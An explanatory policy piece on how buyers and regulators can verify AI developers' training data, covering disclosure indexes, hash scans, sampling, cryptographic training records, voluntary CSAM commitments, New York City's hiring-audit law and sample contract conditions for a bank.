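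Few companies disclose much about their training data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the most recent edition of an annual index, scored 13 developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Five of these concern properties of the training data, such as its size, languages and whether any outsider has access to it. The average score on those five was 15%, and eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, met none of them. The average was 31% on 12 indicators about how companies acquire data.

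Only IBM got full marks on both data acquisition and data properties. AI21 Labs met 11 of the 12 indicators on acquisition but none on properties, so its customers could learn where the data came from but not how much there was. These scores measure only disclosure, so a company could get full marks for accurately describing a badly biased corpus.

### Six kinds of evidence

| Evidence | What it can establish | How a developer could game it |
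|---|---|---|
| Statement | What the developer is willing to claim | Word it vaguely |
| Documentation | Sources, filters and counts that an auditor can question | Leave out awkward sources |
| Certified hash scan | The scanned files match nothing on certain lists | Scan one copy and train on another |
| Queries to an index | How often a phrase occurs in the indexed text | Index only the cleanest part |
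| Supervised sampling | An upper limit on the share of bad items | Offer a cleaner pool than the real one |
| Cryptographic proof | Which data a training run used | Tamper with the recording software |

#### Statements and documentation

Disclosures about training data are often vague. *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's disclosure under California's law, which lists public internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, and data from users and human labellers. A copyright owner can't tell from this list whether OpenAI used a particular work.

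A buyer has more reason to rely on a supplier's statement about its data if the statement is in a contract, because the buyer may be able to claim damages if it proves false. For example, Metaphysic, which makes AI video for film studios, requires the studios to guarantee that the data they supply contain nothing illegal.

Orr argues that even a full list of a corpus's contents would not explain why the developer chose them. A web crawler, for instance, needs rules for which pages to fetch first, and these can favour older, well-linked sites in English. Documentation written afterwards also tends to make a messy process look tidy. An auditor should therefore ask for records made while the corpus was being built, including records of what the developer rejected.

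#### Hash scans, indexes and samples

A child protection organisation can compare a developer's hashes with its own lists without receiving the corpus. Any certificate it issues should state which lists it used and when, how many files it compared, and whether it looked only for exact copies or also for altered ones. A check against a single list could miss a lot of material, as LAION's clean-up showed.

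An index could let outsiders query a secret corpus. The developer would host it and return only counts, such as how often a slur or a sentence from a novel occurs. To test whether the index is complete, an auditor could ask the model to continue distinctive passages. If the model reproduced a page missing from the index, that would suggest the index is incomplete, although the model could have learned the text from near-copies in the corpus.

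In supervised sampling, an auditor visits the developer and reads randomly chosen items. The auditor should pick the random numbers and sample the final training mix rather than an earlier pool. The developer should first hand over a hash of the complete file list, so that any later swap of files can be detected. Even if the auditor finds no bad items in a sample of n, this only shows, with 95% confidence, that the share of bad items in the mix is below about 3/n.

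All of these methods examine a set of files, but none proves that the developer trained the model on those files and nothing else.

#### Cryptographic proof

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, introduced the term "Proof-of-Training-Data" for any procedure that lets a developer convince an outsider which data produced a model. One of their methods relies on a model being unusually good, for a short time, at predicting text it has just been trained on. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, object that such tests often fail to detect undeclared data that a developer adds to the declared set. They propose keeping a record during training instead.

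1. At every training step, software records a hash of the data used, along with fingerprints of the model's parameters before and after the step.
2. Each record incorporates the previous one, so changing any entry breaks the chain.
3. The software recomputes a random selection of steps to check that the recorded data really lead to the recorded result.
4. Outsiders can later verify the chain and ask whether a given passage was in the data.

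The researchers tested this on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. For the largest, it made training up to 19% slower and used up to 11% more memory.

The random checks catch large-scale cheating more reliably than small additions. If the software recomputes 1% of the steps, a developer who uses undeclared data in 300 steps has a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of escaping every check, but one who does so in a single step has a 99% chance. One step in training a large model can cover millions of tokens, enough to include several pirated novels.

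The fast version also assumes that the developer can't tamper with a disguised program running on the developer's own computers. Because the record identifies exact text, a search for a particular passage could miss a slightly altered copy. Even a perfect record wouldn't show whether the data were lawful or balanced.

Zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a claim is true without revealing the data behind it, could protect trade secrets better. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a system called ZkAudit, in which the developer commits to a dataset and a model and proves that training on the dataset produced the model. Auditors can then request calculations on the hidden dataset and model.

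Such proofs are still far too slow for large models. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) cites a system that takes just under a second to prove one update of a model with 10 million parameters. If the time grew in proportion to the model's size, proving 100,000 updates of a model with 70 billion parameters would take about 22 years on the same hardware. Fine-tuning is a more realistic target because it needs far fewer updates. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) proposes proofs for fine-tuning that are tied to records of where the data came from.

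### Voluntary commitments and standards

Eleven AI companies have signed the Safety by Design commitments, which the non-profits Thorn and All Tech Is Human launched in 2024. Signatories promise to detect and remove CSAM in their training data, report any they confirm, and publish their progress. *Safety by Design* (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025) compiles the companies' own accounts of their progress in the year to April 2025, none of which Thorn verified.

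The companies' accounts differ greatly in detail. Google described using hash matching and classifiers, and had found and reported several cases. Anthropic was still setting up hash matching. Meta filtered all its data except datasets that people had fully reviewed or that came from platforms with standard protections. OpenAI wrote one sentence about training data, stating that it takes steps to remove CSAM.

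Mistral AI reported that it had checked 100% of its datasets for CSAM and other exploitative material. In a footnote, it explained that the check was its filter for nudity and other unsuitable content, and that such a filter might miss some features of abuse material. Mistral also declined to disclose how well its classifiers perform. A buyer who read only the percentage would be far too confident that the datasets contain no such material.

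Several formal standards also deal with training data, mostly by telling organisations how to manage it:

- **ISO/IEC 42001** sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, including its policies, risk assessments and records. An outside body can certify compliance, but the certificate covers the organisation's processes and not the contents of a corpus.
- **ISO/IEC 5259** is a series on data quality for machine learning. It defines measures such as balance and representativeness but leaves the choice of target to the user.
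- **IEEE 7003** describes how to look for bias throughout a system's life and document the decisions made about it.
- **The Data & Trust Alliance's provenance standards**, from a group of large companies, specify what information should accompany a dataset, such as its source and permitted uses. They suit data that one company sells to another much better than a web crawl with millions of unknown authors.

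A buyer can save drafting work by using these standards, for example by requiring a particular ISO measure, but still has to specify the reference population and the pass mark.

### What happened when New York required audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers who use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to commission an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races, but the audit does not cover the training corpus. Employers usually lease these tools, and neither they nor their auditors can normally see the vendor's training data, according to *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024).

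For that study, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for audits. They found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that employers must give applicants.

The other employers weren't necessarily breaking the law. It covers only tools that carry enough weight in the decision, and employers judge that for themselves, so two companies could use the same program and only one would need an audit. Others may not use such tools at all. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider can count the employers who comply but not those who don't.

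Publishing can also be riskier than staying silent. The fines come to at most $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation, while an audit that reveals discrimination could lead to a more expensive lawsuit. This may help explain why nearly all the published results looked good.

#### What the audits contained

In *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues examined all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024. The main result in each is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. American agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of a discriminatory effect, though New York City's law sets no minimum.

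Some audits could hardly have detected bias. The law allows test data when there are too few real applicants, and in some cases the applicants' scores came from a random number generator. Employers may also use results pooled from several companies, so an audit can contain little or no data from the employer that publishes it.

In 83% of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was missing, which can change the result. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, for an impact ratio of 0.8, and also assesses 50 people of unknown sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them, its selection rate for women would be 40 out of 150 and the ratio would fall to 0.53. If it selected all 50 women, the ratio would be 1.2. Using this kind of worst-case assumption, Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. The share was 28% under the milder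 assumption that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others.

#### Enforcement

The city checked the audits poorly. In December 2025, the state comptroller published a review of the law's first two years, which the law firm DLA Piper summarises in *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The responsible city agency had found one problem in 32 companies' audits, but the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. When the staff called the city's hotline to test the complaints system, 75% of their calls never reached the agency. The agency has agreed to make most of the recommended changes.

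Wright and colleagues conclude that nobody can tell whether the law has reduced discrimination. Much of the difficulty came from how the city wrote the rules. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that they don't specify how the auditor gets access to the tool, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that future laws require a public archive, a standard format and the preservation of old audits, because some employers had overwritten theirs.

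A rule on training data could fail in the same ways. A developer that can decide whether its corpus needs an audit, or which part to show the auditor, will have a strong incentive to choose what suits it.

### How a bank might write its conditions

Suppose a bank wants a chatbot that answers questions about accounts and cards. Customers can send photographs of letters, so the supplier trained the model on images as well as text. The bank plans to fine-tune it on 50,000 past conversations and connect it to 3,000 help pages. Its conditions could look like this, with invented numbers:

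| Element | Condition |
|---|---|
| Scope | The supplier's training data, the bank's conversations and help pages, and the finished chatbot |
| Threshold | No known abuse images left in the corpus, no customer details in 3,000 randomly chosen conversations, and a gap in correct answers of less than three percentage points between groups |
| Auditor | A firm chosen and paid by the bank, and a child protection organisation for the hash scan |
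| Re-audit trigger | A new model version, more training, a new language or many new help pages, and otherwise every year |
| Test of the model | 5,000 conversations per group, with questions the supplier hasn't seen |

For the pretraining data, the bank would ask for a guarantee in the contract, counts of what each filter removed, and a certificate for the hash scan. It should not ask to see any images the scan matched, because it could then possess illegal images.

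For its own data, the bank would first run software over all 50,000 conversations to remove names and account numbers. If the auditor then finds no customer details in the sample of 3,000, probably no more than about 0.1% of all the conversations, or 50, contain any. If the auditor finds any, the bank has to clean the data again and draw a new sample.

The conditions set no limit on bias in the pretraining corpus. The bank would have trouble verifying such a limit, and compliance would reveal little about how the chatbot treats customers, so testing the chatbot itself makes more sense.

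The auditor would write questions that are the same except for the customer's name or dialect, then compare the chatbot's accuracy between groups. If the chatbot answers about 90% correctly, 5,000 conversations per group give the gap in accuracy a margin of error of about 1.2 percentage points. The chatbot passes only if the whole 95% confidence interval for the gap is within three points of zero, so a chatbot with a true gap of three points would pass about one time in 40. With only 500 conversations per group, the margin would be 3.7 points, so even a chatbot with no gap would fail.

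To test separately for leaks of customer details, the auditor would enter the beginnings of conversations from the fine-tuning data and see whether the chatbot completes them with private information. Conversations left out of training would serve as a control.

The re-audit trigger works only if the bank knows when the model changes. Wan and colleagues found that six of the 13 companies they assessed, including Amazon, Meta and Mistral, had not disclosed how they number and retire versions. The contract should therefore require notice before any change so the bank can repeat its tests first.

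The bank may have disclosure duties of its own. According to *Exploring California's Generative AI Training Data Transparency Act* (Sharron, Waldmann Agarwal and Fattal, 2026), California's training data law also applies to companies that substantially modify or fine-tune a model, with some exemptions.

A large developer might well refuse some of these terms, especially supervised access to its corpus. Several banks demanding the same terms would have more influence than one. In the transparency index, companies that mainly sell to businesses scored higher than others, which suggests that business customers can get more information if they insist. If the supplier still refuses, the bank can choose another supplier or rely on the contractual guarantee and its own tests, which would leave much of the corpus unchecked.

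### Secrecy, cost and small developers

Developers argue that their choice of data is a trade secret. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to block California's disclosure law while xAI challenges it, partly on this ground. On 18 November, xAI asked an appeals court to reverse that decision, and the court had not ruled by 28 November, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026).

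Trade secrecy is a much stronger argument against publishing a corpus than against a confidential audit, in which the auditor sees the corpus but publishes only the method and results. Wan and colleagues note that copyright lawsuits also discourage openness about training data. A confidential audit doesn't remove that concern, because a court might order the developer to hand over the findings, so some companies may prefer not to audit their data.

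The cost of an audit would probably be modest for a company that trains its own models. IBM told Wan and colleagues that building its Granite 3 8B model had cost about $10 million, including $4 million for processing data and $2 million for the final pretraining run. If Liu and Sharma's method slowed that run by 19%, it would add about $380,000, or 4% of the total.

The burden is much heavier for small developers. A $200,000 audit adds 2% to IBM's budget, but costs four times as much as the whole project for a start-up that spends $50,000 on fine-tuning. One solution is to make each company responsible only for the data it adds. Another is to share audits of public datasets. An auditor could check one version of a dataset and publish its hash, and any developer using the same files could cite the result. As New York's pooled audits showed, companies can't share tests of behaviour in the same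 way, because each company uses the model differently.

Exempting all small organisations would be simpler, but it would also exempt some publishers of widely used datasets, such as LAION.
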